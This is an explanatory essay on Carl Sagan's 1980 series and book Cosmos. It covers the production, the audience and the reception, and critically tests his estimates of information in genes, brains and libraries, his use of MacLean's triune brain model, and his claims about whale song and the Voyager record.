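# Carl Sagan's Cosmos (1980) on brains, information and nuclear self-destruction

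## The series, the book and their audience

*Cosmos: A Personal Voyage* is an American television series in thirteen hour-long parts about the universe, the history of life and the history of science. The astronomer Carl Sagan presented the series and co-wrote it with Ann Druyan, a novelist, and Steven Soter, an astronomer. KCET, a public television station in Los Angeles, produced it, and PBS, the network of American public stations, broadcast it on Sunday evenings from 28 September to 21 December 1980. A book by Sagan, also called *Cosmos*, came out alongside the series, with one chapter for each episode.

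Most of the series is about astronomy, but two of the later episodes focus on the human species. Episode 11, "The Persistence of Memory" (7 December), covers how living things have stored what they need to know, first in genes, then in brains, then in libraries. Episode 13, "Who Speaks for Earth?" (21 December), is about whether a species that has learned so much will destroy itself with nuclear weapons. The Cold War had worsened by the time these episodes aired. Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for a year, and President Carter had asked the Senate to put off the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms. On 4 November, between the sixth and seventh episodes, American voters elected Ronald Reagan, who had promised to rearm.

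### How the series came about

Sagan was 45 when the series began and a professor at Cornell University, where he ran a laboratory for planetary studies. He had worked on NASA's Mariner, Viking and Voyager missions. He was already famous. *The Cosmic Explainer*, Frederic Golden's cover story in *Time* of 20 October 1980, put the sales of his books in the millions, and he was a regular guest on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*. His book *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), on the evolution of human intelligence, had won a Pulitzer Prize, and episode 11 returns to that subject.

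The series grew out of Sagan's disappointment with media coverage of the Viking mission to Mars. Two Viking spacecraft landed there in 1976, and Sagan belonged to the team that handled their pictures. He recalled in *Cosmos* (1980) that television ignored the mission almost entirely, and that the press lost what interest it had once it became clear that the landers would not settle whether Mars has life. When the scientists corrected an early report that the Martian sky was blue, saying it was pinkish yellow, the reporters booed good-naturedly. Sagan and B. Gentry Lee, who directed Viking's data analysis and mission planning, thought the media had misjudged the public, and they set up a company to make science programmes.

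According to PBS SoCal, the broadcaster that KCET now belongs to, KCET's head of programme development, Greg Andorfer, was also proposing an astronomy series in 1976, called "The Heavens". His colleague Chuck Allen reportedly then noticed Sagan on the *Tonight Show*. This is consistent with Sagan's account, which credits Andorfer with bringing him the station's proposal.

The station hired Adrian Malone, the British producer of Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, to run the project. *Time* reported disputes between Sagan and Malone's team over scientific accuracy and personality, and Sagan admitted that his constant questions had ruffled people. Production took three years, with a staff of 150 and filming at 40 locations in twelve countries. *Time* put the budget at $8.5 million, which seems to combine about $6.3 million for production with just over $2 million for promotion. The funders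 included the oil company Atlantic Richfield, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, two private foundations and the BBC.

Sagan had a civic purpose as well as a scientific one. In *Cosmos: An Appreciation*, a short text he wrote to launch the series, he complained that almost nobody understood the science and technology that dominated their lives. The Library of Congress essay *Carl Sagan*, drawn from his papers, quotes him calling this "a clear prescription for disaster especially in a democracy".

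Filming gave Sagan a further reason to bring politics into a series on astronomy. In the Mojave Desert, US Air Force planes on bombing runs at a nearby range kept interrupting the crew as they acted out a Mars landing with a full-size model of Viking. In Alexandria, the Egyptian Air Force practised strafing runs on their hotel every morning from nine to eleven. NATO manoeuvres delayed permission to film on the Greek island of Samos until the last moment. A Czech fighter circled over the crew on a country road until someone explained their walkie-talkies. Soviet officials discouraged a visit to Kaluga, the home of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and the crew later learned that dissidents were due to be tried there. Sagan wrote that these experiences "confirmed my resolve to treat, when relevant, social questions" on screen and in print.

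### What the book has that the series lacks

Sagan wrote the book while he, Druyan and Soter were writing the scripts, and each text influenced the other. The episodes follow the chapters fairly closely, but not exactly. The book goes deeper into many topics, because a public television programme had to fit into 58 minutes and 30 seconds and few viewers in 1980 could pause or rewind it. The Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, appears only in the series, because Sagan had already used it in *The Dragons of Eden*. He also shortened the book's account of the rocket engineer Robert Goddard's life, because he had written about Goddard in *Broca's Brain*.

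A number or caveat in the book's treatment of the arguments from episodes 11 and 13 may never have reached the television audience, which was much larger than the book's. Only Sagan's name is on the book's cover, but he acknowledged that Druyan and Soter had contributed to the basic ideas as well as the wording, so what people call Sagan's argument is partly theirs. The version of the series also matters, since a re-edited one from around 1990 is shorter and adds new epilogues, the Cosmos Updates.

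### Counting the audience

Three very different audience figures circulate, and they count different things.

The smallest audience figure is the closest to a measurement. Three weeks into the run, Time reported that the first two episodes had drawn "perhaps as many as 10 million each", possibly more than any regular series in the history of PBS. That is an estimate of the American audience for a single evening. *Cosmos* held the American public television audience record until Ken Burns's *The Civil War* in 1990.

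In the book's introduction, Sagan estimates the worldwide audience "at this writing" at 140 million people, or 3 percent of humanity. But he dated the introduction May 1980, four months before PBS showed the first episode. Either the number is a forecast, or someone added it in a later printing without changing the date. The second explanation is quite possible, because later printings did change the front matter (one of them records Sagan's death in 1996). The percentage doesn't settle the question, since 140 million was about 3 percent of the world's population in 1980 and for several years afterwards. In either case, the figure is not a count of the people who watched in the autumn of 1980.

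The largest estimate of the series' audience, from Cornell Alumni Magazine's *The Sagan Files*, is over 500 million people in sixty countries. Smithsonian magazine says only "hundreds of millions of people worldwide". Both are running totals, increased by foreign sales and repeats. Grasso (2016), in *‘Time’ Magazine Featuring Carl Sagan and Ronald Reagan, 1980*, recalls that American stations repeated *Cosmos* during fundraising drives throughout the 1980s because it reliably drew viewers. No published tally seems to support the figure of 500 million, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. A search for firmer numbers could start with Sagan's papers at the Library of Congress, which include a folder of ratings and schedules from 1980 to 1982.

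*Cosmos* spent 70 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list and 50 on that of *Publishers Weekly*, and sold more than 900,000 copies in that time. Worldwide sales have since reached about five million. It was the best-selling science book ever published in English until Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* (1988).

The series also won two Emmys and a Peabody Award for 1980, which went jointly to KCET, Malone and Sagan. In its citation, the Peabody jury called the programme "intriguing, exciting and exhilarating". The book won the 1981 Hugo Award for non-fiction, which science fiction readers vote on.

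### Reviewers and letter writers

Most reviewers liked the science but disliked some of the staging. DeMott, in *A Potpourri of Special Fare*, Time's preview of the autumn season, called Sagan's "ship of the imagination" hokey and the first episode "light on theme and heavy on overture". He still recommended the series for its effects and for a presenter who plainly loved his subject. The cover story a few weeks later was similarly mixed. It criticized "more than a few milligrams of arrogance" in the series, too many shots of Sagan's profile, and overly flowery prose, but Time had no doubt that he made science palatable.

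The book was also warmly received. Kirkus Reviews called it "Sagan at his best" in October 1980, and the novelist James Michener praised its "iridescent" style in *The New York Times Book Review* in January 1981. A review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Cosmos* (1981), called the series "brilliant" and saw a political use for it. Its reviewer watched the seventh episode, on the early Greek scientists of Samos, while thinking about news of American campaigns to remove books from schools.

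Scientists were more divided. Some of Sagan's colleagues told the magazine that ego drove him, that he overstated his case, that he gave others too little credit, and that he blurred the line between fact and speculation. Golden judged that these critics were probably a minority, because most scientists knew how much research depended on public support. The last complaint is the relevant one for episodes 11 and 13, and scholars have since returned to it. A later dissertation, *Carl Sagan's Cosmos*, uses the series as a case study to argue that popularising science can turn information into a kind of science fiction.

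Many ordinary viewers wrote to Sagan. The Library of Congress guide to his papers, *The Seth MacFarlane Collection of the Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan Archive* (2017), lists about 26 boxes of *Cosmos* fan mail and replies, with some of the mail sorted by US state. Incoming letters fill six folders for September and October 1980, nine for November and ten for December, so the mail appears to have grown as the series went on, although folders are a crude measure. The guide also lists five folders of correspondence about *Cosmos* and creationism, and a file of crank letters that Sagan labelled "fissured ceramics".

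People who write to a television presenter are not typical viewers, so their letters cannot show what the audience at large took away. Nobody appears to have surveyed the 1980 audience. The nearest thing is *The Pitfalls of Popularizing Science Beyond the Proverbial Choir*, a study of the 2014 remake that polled 2,487 Americans that July. It found that 7.1 percent said they had watched one episode and 2.4 percent all thirteen. Nielsen ratings put the show's reach at 1.3 percent of households. The researchers worried, as their title makes plain, that such programmes reach people who already care about science. This may apply less to 1980, when viewers had far fewer channels to choose from, but no data exist to check.

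### The charge that Cosmos preached

The book opens with the sentence "The Cosmos is all that is or ever was or ever will be." It has the rhythm of a prayer, and several Christian reviewers read it as the opening statement of a rival creed.

The most engaging of them was a priest writing in the Jesuit magazine *America* (1981). He had used *Cosmos* for spiritual reading and admired Sagan as a teacher, but he objected to what he called Sagan's "atheology", a steady and gratuitous rejection of any mind behind the universe. He pointed out that Sagan kept describing mindless processes as if they had intentions, saying that nature selects, evolution practises and DNA knows. He also noted that Sagan taught that arguments from authority are worthless, yet viewers who could not check a claim about neutrinos or black holes accepted it because they trusted Sagan. The priest was happy to trust him on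 such claims, but feared that young viewers would extend the same trust to Sagan's opinions about God.

Some evidence supports him. In *As Fox-TV re-creates ‘Cosmos’ series, Carl Sagan’s following grows*, a Religion News Service report on American atheists and humanists, Winston (2014) wrote that many of them credited the original series with encouraging their break with organised religion. These people had already left, however, and their accounts don't show how many viewers reacted that way. If "Cosmos" in the opening sentence means everything that exists, the sentence is true by definition and rules out nothing, including God. If it means the physical universe, the sentence is a philosophical claim that astronomical observation could not confirm.

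The evangelical theologian Clark Pinnock went further in *Sagan's Humanist Metaphysic*, published in Christianity Today in November 1981. He found a complete story of salvation in *Cosmos*, in which quarrelsome humans are rescued from the sky when contact with an older civilisation shows them how petty their divisions are. Pinnock asked why contact should have that effect. He argued that the aliens might be worse than we are, and that a message to love one another would be nothing new. He also quoted Sagan's language of worship: "does it not make sense to revere the Sun and stars?"

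Pinnock complained that Sagan presented theory as fact. He was objecting to Sagan's treatment of evolution, where the complaint is weak because the evidence for common descent was overwhelming in 1981 and is stronger now. The complaint applies better to Sagan's claims about how contact with aliens would affect human politics, since he had no evidence for them and could not have had any.

Scholars of rhetoric later made a similar case without the theology. In *Science and the sacred cosmos*, Thomas Lessl (1985) argued that the series uses evolution as the doctrine for a cosmology that answers questions people used to bring to religion. In Sagan's story, matter becomes life, life becomes conscious, and science stands at the summit. A scientist therefore speaks for the process that made everyone, a much larger role than reporting results. On this reading, Sagan was trying to renew, on behalf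 of science, the kind of bond between science and the rest of society that religion once supplied. Lynda Walsh, on Oxford University Press's blog, placed him in the older role of the prophet and compared the ship of the imagination to a chapel, with a glowing altar and Vangelis's music for a hymnal.

These critics are right about the manner, and Sagan would hardly have disagreed. In his later book *The Demon-Haunted World*, he called science "a profound source of spirituality". Halverson (2026), in *Carl Sagan as a Theorist of Religion*, treats this side of him as an asset and proposes that his work could help scholars of religion with problems such as how to define "religious experience".

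The better defence is that Sagan warns in the introduction to *Cosmos* that parts of chapters 9 and 10 may already be out of date, and scriptures do not usually carry such a warning. The physicist Frederick Reines believed he had found that neutrinos come in three states and have mass. This might explain why detectors caught too few of them from the Sun, and might even mean that the universe will one day stop expanding. Sagan added that future experiments would settle the matter. Later experiments showed that neutrinos change from one kind to another and have mass, though far too little to halt the expansion. But Sagan's warning covers only claims that experiments can test. No result about anything in the book bears on Pinnock's final question, which was why anyone should revere life if blind chance produced it.

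## Information in genes and brains

Sagan put numbers on much of what he claimed about genes and brains, so those claims can be tested by measurement. In chapter 11 of *Cosmos*, he measures information in bits. A bit, short for binary digit, is the answer to one unambiguous yes-or-no question. Specifying whether a lamp is on or off takes one bit. Specifying one of the 26 letters of the alphabet takes five, because five answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possibilities, while four distinguish only 16.

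Sagan then asked how many bits an animal needs to live. A whale inherits in its DNA the ability to turn plankton into blubber and to hold its breath on a dive a kilometre deep, but it has to learn who its mother is. Sagan called the inherited information the gene library and the learned information the brain library, and he estimated the size of each.

| Where the information is | Sagan's count in bits | The same amount in print |
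|---|---|---|
| A virus | 10⁴ (ten thousand) | 1 page |
| A bacterium | 10⁶ (a million) | 100 pages |
| An amoeba | 4 × 10⁸ (400 million) | 80 volumes |
| The genes of a human or a whale | 5 × 10⁹ (5 billion) | 1,000 volumes |
| A human brain | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) | 20 million volumes |

At 10,000 bits per page (2,000 letters at five bits each), a 500-page volume holds 5 million bits. The 5 billion bits in the genes would fill a thousand volumes, and the 100 trillion bits in the brain would fill 20 million. The brain library is thus 20,000 times larger. Sagan said "some ten thousand times", which is close enough given how rough these numbers are.

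Sagan argued that genes serve an animal well while its surroundings stay much as they were for its ancestors. Genes are not enough if the animal has to do something too complicated for a few billion bits, or if its surroundings change too fast. "That is why we have brains," he wrote.

Sagan began the chapter by cautioning that intelligence also takes judgment, meaning the way an animal coordinates and uses its information. He needed this caveat because humans and whales are equal on his gene count. Their brain cell counts differ, but those don't measure judgment either. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion neurons for the human cortex and 6 to 11 billion for those of whales and elephants.

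### How good was the gene count?

DNA is a chain of chemical units called base pairs. Each position can hold any of four letters, so it takes two bits to specify. The complete human sequence has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2 billion bits, which would fill some 1,200 volumes. Sagan's figure was about a fifth too low, which is good for an estimate made two decades before anyone had sequenced a human genome.

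Sagan's figures for simpler organisms are examples more than typical values. The single page he gave for a virus would hold about 5,000 base pairs, but some giant viruses have over two million. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, which hold about nine times the million bits he gave for a bacterium. His figure is close to the size of the smallest genome known for a bacterium that can grow on its own.

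The more serious problem is that these figures measure the total amount of DNA, and Sagan treated all of it as instructions. Only 1 to 2 percent of the human genome codes for proteins. Other stretches control when and where genes switch on, and biologists disagree about how much of the remainder does anything. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, reported biochemical activity across about 80 percent of it. Critics replied that activity doesn't prove function, because cells copy plenty of DNA into RNA to no useful effect. Comparisons between mammals, which look for sequences that natural selection has kept from changing, suggest that roughly a tenth of the genome is functional. If that is right, the functional DNA would fill about 120 of the gene library's 1,200 volumes.

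Genome size is also a poor guide to complexity. Sagan's table rises steadily from virus to human because of the organisms he chose. An onion has about five times as much DNA per cell as a person, some lungfish have thirty times as much or more, and a small fern from New Caledonia has about fifty times as much. Biologists called this mismatch the C-value paradox before *Cosmos* appeared. Repetitive DNA, which can spread through a genome without helping the organism, explains much of it. The amoeba was an especially awkward choice because the measurements in circulation at the time, which dated from the 1960s and are unreliable, gave some amoeba species far more DNA than humans have.

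### How good was the brain count?

Sagan put the number of connections in the human cortex at 10¹⁴ and said that the brain's information content in bits was probably comparable, or about one bit per connection. In *Cosmos #11 Persistence of Memory*, a set of course notes on the television episode, Steven Dutch explains that a cell is either transmitting to its neighbour or not, which is one yes-or-no answer.

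*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons, where Sagan had "perhaps a hundred billion". His number of connections has held up well. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of spines, the tiny projections where many neurons receive their signals, at about 100 trillion in the human cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses, or connections, per cubic millimetre. At that density, the human cortex, with a volume of about half a litre, would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ connections.

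One bit for each is harder to defend. Synapses vary in strength, so they are more like dimmers than switches. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, allowed five bits per synapse and got 5 × 10¹⁴ bits for the whole brain. They called even this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. On the other hand, neither figure includes the wiring diagram. If any neuron could connect to any other, it would take about 36 bits to specify which of the 86 billion a given connection leads to. (Most connections are local, so the real number is smaller.)

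Synapses may also be the wrong thing to count. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, collects evidence that they can't fully account for memory. Most spines in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses are dismantled during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that gene activity inside the cell stores some of the memory.

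A bigger difficulty is that Sagan defined the brain library as what an animal has learned, but counted how much its brain could hold. Zheng and Meister approached the contents by asking how fast people take in and use information, which they estimate at about 10 bits per second. A good typist makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that the real figure is between 1.0 and 1.5, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*. Zheng and Meister rounded it to one, which gives 10 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this kind of measurement includes only choices that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, and leaves out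 details such as how hard the typist presses it.

The figure in bits per second is a rate, while Sagan's is an amount stored, so they do not contradict each other. Multiplying the rate by a lifetime makes them comparable. A hundred years is about 3 billion seconds, so a person who learned at 10 bits per second and never slept would acquire 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. In Sagan's units that is 6,000 volumes rather than 20 million, and only about five times the size of the genome.

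This estimate could be too low. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account occupies most of the nervous system. If learning to walk or play the violin stores information that never passes through deliberate thought, the lifetime total must be higher. Zheng and Meister doubted that unconscious learning adds much. Their main example was an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual systems adjusted to the narrower range of angles. Narrowing the possible orientations from 180 degrees to 40 corresponds to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation is weak support for a claim about unconscious learning in general.

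Even Sagan's larger number is too small for a complete record of experience. Dutch calculated that a century of film at 32 frames per second, with each frame compressed to 50,000 bytes, would need 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, 400 times the number of connections.

### Did genes run out of room?

Sagan's argument about why brains evolved depends less on these totals than he implied, and the part about speed doesn't depend on them at all. A genome changes over generations, through mutation and selection, whereas a brain can change in seconds. An animal whose surroundings change within its lifetime therefore benefits from being able to learn, whether its genes or its brain hold more information.

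Sagan's claim about running out of room is weaker, because lungfish cells carry far more DNA than ours do. A species can probably maintain only a limited amount of *useful* DNA, since every generation adds copying errors and selection can remove only so many of them, but Sagan didn't make that argument. His numbers do imply that genes have to supply general rules for wiring, because six billion bits cannot list 100 trillion connections one by one. Zheng and Meister describe how this works in the retina, where about a hundred types of neuron repeat across the whole field of view. A change in one gene can alter the same circuit in thousands of places.

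"That is why we have brains" is also too simple as history. Zheng and Meister discuss a long-standing view that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal can do this without learning. The need to know more than genes can supply explains why some brains are large better than it explains why brains exist at all.

### The triune brain

Sagan took his account of the brain's structure from the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean. MacLean held that the human brain consists of three formations that evolved one after another and still have partly separate mentalities. He called this the triune brain.

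In Sagan's version, the brainstem at the centre controls heartbeat and breathing. The R-complex (R for reptilian) lies over it and is the seat of aggression, ritual, territoriality and social hierarchy. Sagan dated it to reptilian ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago, and wrote that everyone has "something like the brain of a crocodile" deep inside the skull. The limbic system surrounds the R-complex and is a major source of moods, emotions and care for the young. He dated it to early mammals. The cerebral cortex, on the outside, handles reading, mathematics and music, and he dated it to our primate ancestors, only millions of years ago.

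Sagan explained the brain's layers by comparing the brain to a city. Many of New York's main streets date from the seventeenth century, its waterworks from the nineteenth and its electrical power system from the twentieth. Nobody could close the city to rebuild it, so each new system had to fit around the old ones. The brain also had to keep working while it evolved, so, Sagan argued, its old parts remain in use even where they are out of date.

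Pogliano's *Lucky Triune Brain* traces how Sagan came to the idea. He heard MacLean lecture in Philadelphia in December 1971 and wrote to say he was enthralled. The three brains reminded him of Freud's id, ego and superego, and of Plato's charioteer with two horses. He suggested that introspection, or perhaps a psychotropic drug, ought to be able to demonstrate them. People can notice through introspection that they feel torn, but not where in the brain the feelings arise or when those regions evolved. MacLean was glad of Sagan's friendship but wary of the publicity. When Sagan suggested that he might appear on the programme, MacLean said viewers would know he had "gone over the hill".

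MacLean did have experimental evidence. McGill University's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* describes a male monkey that stopped threatening its own reflection after MacLean removed part of the supposed reptilian layer. Pogliano reports that hamsters raised from birth without a neocortex (the bulk of the cortex in mammals) still played, mated and reared their young, but that their maternal behaviour suffered when the damage extended to an older region nearby. These results tie certain behaviours to certain regions, but they are not evidence that the brain evolved by adding layers. Only comparisons between species can test that claim about ancestry.

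Those comparisons contradicted MacLean's model. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) points out that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions and differ mainly in their proportions, just as an elephant's trunk is not a new structure on top of a snout. The basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian layer, already existed in the earliest jawed fish, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes. Reptiles also have a cortex. According to McGill University's *The Triune Brain/Limbic System Model*, anatomists mistook part of it for a more primitive structure until evidence from its chemistry and connections showed otherwise. The oldest regions also changed. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports clusters of neurons in the human brainstem that other species lack.

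The proposed division of labour between brain regions is also wrong. Steffen and colleagues note that the hippocampus, supposedly part of the emotional brain, is a key area for memory, and that emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system. The brainstem also helps control whether the cortex is asleep or awake, so the cortex does not simply control the rest of the brain.

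Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen made the evolutionary objection in their 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Animals branched out from common ancestors, so living lizards are our distant cousins, not our ancestors. Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020) reports that the three also checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and only two of those described it correctly.

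Sagan's use of the model is partly excusable, because much of the published criticism came after 1980. He also introduced the model as MacLean's "provocative insight", but he then built on it as if it were settled. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who knew MacLean, told Pogliano that even as a young neuroscientist he had thought the model relied on a long-abandoned view of evolution as progress.

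MacLean's defenders can still make a modest case. He chose the word "triune" because press reports had suggested that people had three separate brains, and *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* also warns against reading his theory as a simple stack. McGill University's history accepts that some brain structures are older than others and that mammals have kept some fairly primitive circuits for emotions such as fear. Describing brain evolution in stages is also still respectable, and *Five Breakthroughs* presents it as a series of ordered modifications from the first animals with left and right sides to humans. Deacon himself credited MacLean's theory with leading to useful research.

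Sagan's example of New York City supports a better analogy for the brain than the one he drew from it. The city built a bridge to Brooklyn where the ferry terminal had been, because it owned the land and the main roads already met there, and later built a tunnel in the same place. This reuse and alteration of old structures is much closer to what comparative neuroscientists describe than the idea of a crocodile's brain surviving under a human one.

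Several of Sagan's conclusions do not depend on MacLean's model. People can learn to behave differently whether or not they have a reptile brain, so his hopeful claim that "we can change ourselves" stands. People may also inherit tendencies towards aggression or obedience, though the evidence for that has to come from studies of behaviour and heredity. Sagan does need the model for his claim that those tendencies belong to a separate ancient organ which the cortex must hold in check, a claim he later applied to war. He also needs it for his description of the cortex as what distinguishes our species, although every mammal has a neocortex, including the whales he praised at the start of the chapter.

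### Other kinds of minds

Sagan believed that the human brain, like the human body, was partly the product of accidents. We have five fingers, he wrote, because we descend from a Devonian fish with five bones in its fins. If the Earth started over, probably nothing much like a human would appear. He thought the chance of finding beings on another planet who looked very like us was near zero, but that the chance of finding other forms of intelligence was higher.

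Sagan speculated about how intelligent beings on other worlds might think. Their equivalent of neurons might be superconductors working at very low temperatures, in which case they would think ten million times faster than we do. Their neurons might communicate by radio instead of touching, so that one being could be spread over many bodies or even many planets. They might have 10²⁴ neural connections, or 10³⁴, compared with our 10¹⁴. The passage is not a warning about machines, and Sagan expected such beings to be curious about us.

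A brain with faster components would not necessarily think faster. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same as their figure for an entire person, so slow neurons alone can't explain the pace of human thought. They attribute much of the slowness to people thinking about one thing at a time. A mind spread over several planets would also be limited by the speed of light, which, as Sagan says later in the chapter, nothing can exceed. If it occupied Earth and Mars, a signal between the two halves would take at least three minutes.

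## Memory outside the body, and the loss of the Library of Alexandria

The third step of Sagan's argument follows the same pattern as the second. Animals evolved brains when genes could no longer store enough information, and people began to store information outside their bodies when they needed to know more than a brain could conveniently hold. "The warehouse of that memory is called the library," he wrote. Without libraries, he argued, people would know only what they had happened to be told, and each retelling would muddle it further. Nearly a hundred generations have lived since the Library of Alexandria was founded.

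This kind of memory is often called extrasomatic, meaning "outside the body". Chapter 11 of *Cosmos* describes the idea without using the word. Sagan had used it three years earlier in *The Dragons of Eden* for information stored outside our bodies, with writing as the main example. He did not coin the word. *More on the Origins of "Biocultural"* (2013) quotes a 1970 passage in which Binford credits the anthropologist Leslie White with defining culture, in 1959, as man's "extra-somatic means of adaptation". White's sense is much broader than Sagan's. It covers everything people learn rather than inherit, including most of what Sagan put in the brain library.

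Sagan was vague about when this step happened. The book puts it "perhaps ten thousand years ago", while the television version, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Carl Sagan's*, has "maybe tens of thousands". Neither date fits writing, which Sagan placed about 5,000 years ago. The book's date roughly fits the small clay tokens Near Eastern farmers used to count goods, and the earlier date would fit cave paintings.

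Brains probably hadn't run out of room, either. Dutch estimated the storage needed by someone who speaks 40 foreign languages, which he gives as the human record. At 10,000 words per language and ten letters per word, the vocabulary takes up 4 megabytes, and allowing ten times as much for grammar brings it to 40. That is about three millionths of Sagan's figure for the brain. The first writers recorded grain purchases and land sales on tablets so that both parties could check them later without having to trust each other's memory.

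A society can have a communal memory without writing. In *The Expanding Memory*, the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan described how societies without writing leave their less everyday knowledge to specialists such as elders, bards and priests. Some of these specialists are very accurate. Indian priests passed on the Vedas by recitation for many centuries, using drills that made errors easy to catch. Sagan was right that casual retelling garbles things, but he underrated how accurately trained people can pass on knowledge. Writing also allows knowledge to outlast everyone who knows it.

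### How big is a library?

Sagan estimated that a great library holds about 10¹⁴ bits in words and perhaps 10¹⁵ in pictures. He put this at ten thousand times the information in the genes and roughly ten times that in a brain. Those ratios can't both be right, because by his own count a brain holds 20,000 times as much as the genes, so a library with ten times as much as a brain would hold 200,000 times as much as the genes.

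| What is counted | Bits | Relative to the genes | Relative to a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 10¹⁴ | 20,000 times | the same |
| Words and pictures | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 220,000 times | 11 times |

Sagan seems to have counted only words when comparing the library with genes, but both words and pictures when comparing it with brains. The difference matters to his argument because, counting words alone, a great library holds no more information than one person's brain.

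The picture figure is also the softest of the lot. As Dutch explains, storing an image dot by dot is extremely redundant, and recording blocks of a single colour instead can cut the space to a few percent. A saving on that scale would make the pictures smaller than the words. Sagan knew that such counts were crude. In a footnote he noted that all the world's books contain no more information than the video broadcast in one large American city in a year, and added, "Not all bits have equal value." (The 10¹⁴ bits of words, incidentally, come to 12.5 terabytes, which now fits on a single hard drive.)

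Sagan also overstated how much of a great library one person can read. He said that someone who finishes a book a week will read a few thousand in a lifetime, about a tenth of a percent of the greatest libraries. Sixty years at that pace is 3,120 books, or about 0.016 percent of 20 million volumes. The lower figure strengthens his point that "the trick is to know which books to read."

A better argument for the library than its size is that it holds what thousands of people knew, and any reader can consult it. Two brains hold twice as much as one, but much of it is the same, and neither person can look things up in the other's brain. Zlotnik and Vansintjan (2019), in *Memory*, proposed widening the scientific definition of memory to include storage outside the brain, partly because of information technology. Under a definition like that, Sagan's phrase "communal memory" is more than a metaphor.

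### Do whales have one too?

Sagan claimed that humans are the only species known to keep a communal memory outside both their genes and their brains. Earlier in the same chapter, he described whale song, which seems like a possible counterexample. Members of a group of whales sing the same song together, and it changes from month to month. Whales that break off when they leave their winter waters may resume at the right note six months later. He estimated that a humpback's song contains about a million bits of information, comparable to the *Iliad*.

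Sagan's estimate of the information in a humpback song is probably far too high. He treated the song as a tonal language, assuming that differences in sound carry meaning. In 2006 Ryuji Suzuki, John Buck and Peter Tyack measured how predictable the sequences of sounds in humpback songs are, and estimated that they carry less than one bit per second. A fifteen-minute song would then hold under 900 bits. In *Cosmos with Cosmos Episode 11*, part of a weekly rewatch for the Planetary Society (which Sagan co-founded), Dreier (2014) also objected that song alone is no sign of high intelligence, since coyotes, dogs and birds communicate by sound.

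Even a short song can be culture, though. Whales learn their songs from one another, and biologists have followed new ones spreading eastward across the South Pacific from one population to the next. This doesn't contradict Sagan, who did not say that only humans share what they learn. The song exists only in the whales' brains and, briefly, in the water, so it would be lost if every singer died.

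Ants are a harder case for Sagan's claim. A scent trail to food is information that the whole colony uses, and it is stored outside the ants' genes and brains. But it fades quickly and can represent very little beyond a route and how good the food is. Sagan's claim holds if he meant a lasting record that can be about anything, as he evidently did.

### How long each kind of memory lasts

Near the end of the chapter, Sagan compared the ages of the information in genes, books and brains. Most of the information in our genes is at least millions of years old, and some is billions of years old. Information in books is at most thousands of years old, and information in brains is only decades old. He concluded that "the long-lived information is not the characteristically human information."

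Sagan offered the Voyager record as the exception. Each of the two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carries a gold-plated copper disc with greetings, photographs, natural sounds, whale song and an hour and a half of music. The book counts greetings in sixty languages, though the usual figure, which Dreier's article also gives, is 55. The disc also holds an hour of electrical activity from Ann Druyan's brain, heart, eyes and muscles, compressed and turned into sound. Sagan expected the record to last a billion years because cosmic rays and dust wear things away so slowly between the stars.

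His comparison mixes two ways of lasting. The record will survive as a physical object, while genes last for billions of years only because organisms keep copying them. DNA itself is fragile, and the oldest that anyone had sequenced by 2022, from sediment in Greenland, was about two million years old. Books are closer to genes than to the record. No manuscript survives from Homer's time, and we can read the *Iliad* because people kept copying it.

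Dreier raised a different problem, that the episode hardly considers how anyone who found the record would make sense of it. He also thought the title was wrong, because the previous episode had explained that everything in the universe eventually ends: "Memory doesn't persist—it perishes." The second complaint is a bit harsh, since a billion years is a long time by human standards. The first is fair, and Sagan partly conceded it in the book, where he wrote that many or most of the messages would be indecipherable but that it was important to try.

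### Viewers on the library scene

On television, Sagan made the case for books while walking through the New York Public Library, where he marked off along the shelves how much one person could read in a lifetime. Later writers disagree sharply about the scene. Lee Mandelo (2013), in *Exploring Carl Sagan's Cosmos*, called episode 11 a favourite, mostly for its last twenty minutes, and admitted to sometimes crying at them. Mandelo found the thought of how few books fit into a life "at once stunning and devastating". The Marginalian's *Carl Sagan on Books* (2012) also praised the scene warmly. Dreier considered this the weakest episode of the series "by far" and would have cut most of the scene, which he thought ended what momentum the episode had. Yet he too got chills at the line about an author speaking inside the reader's head.

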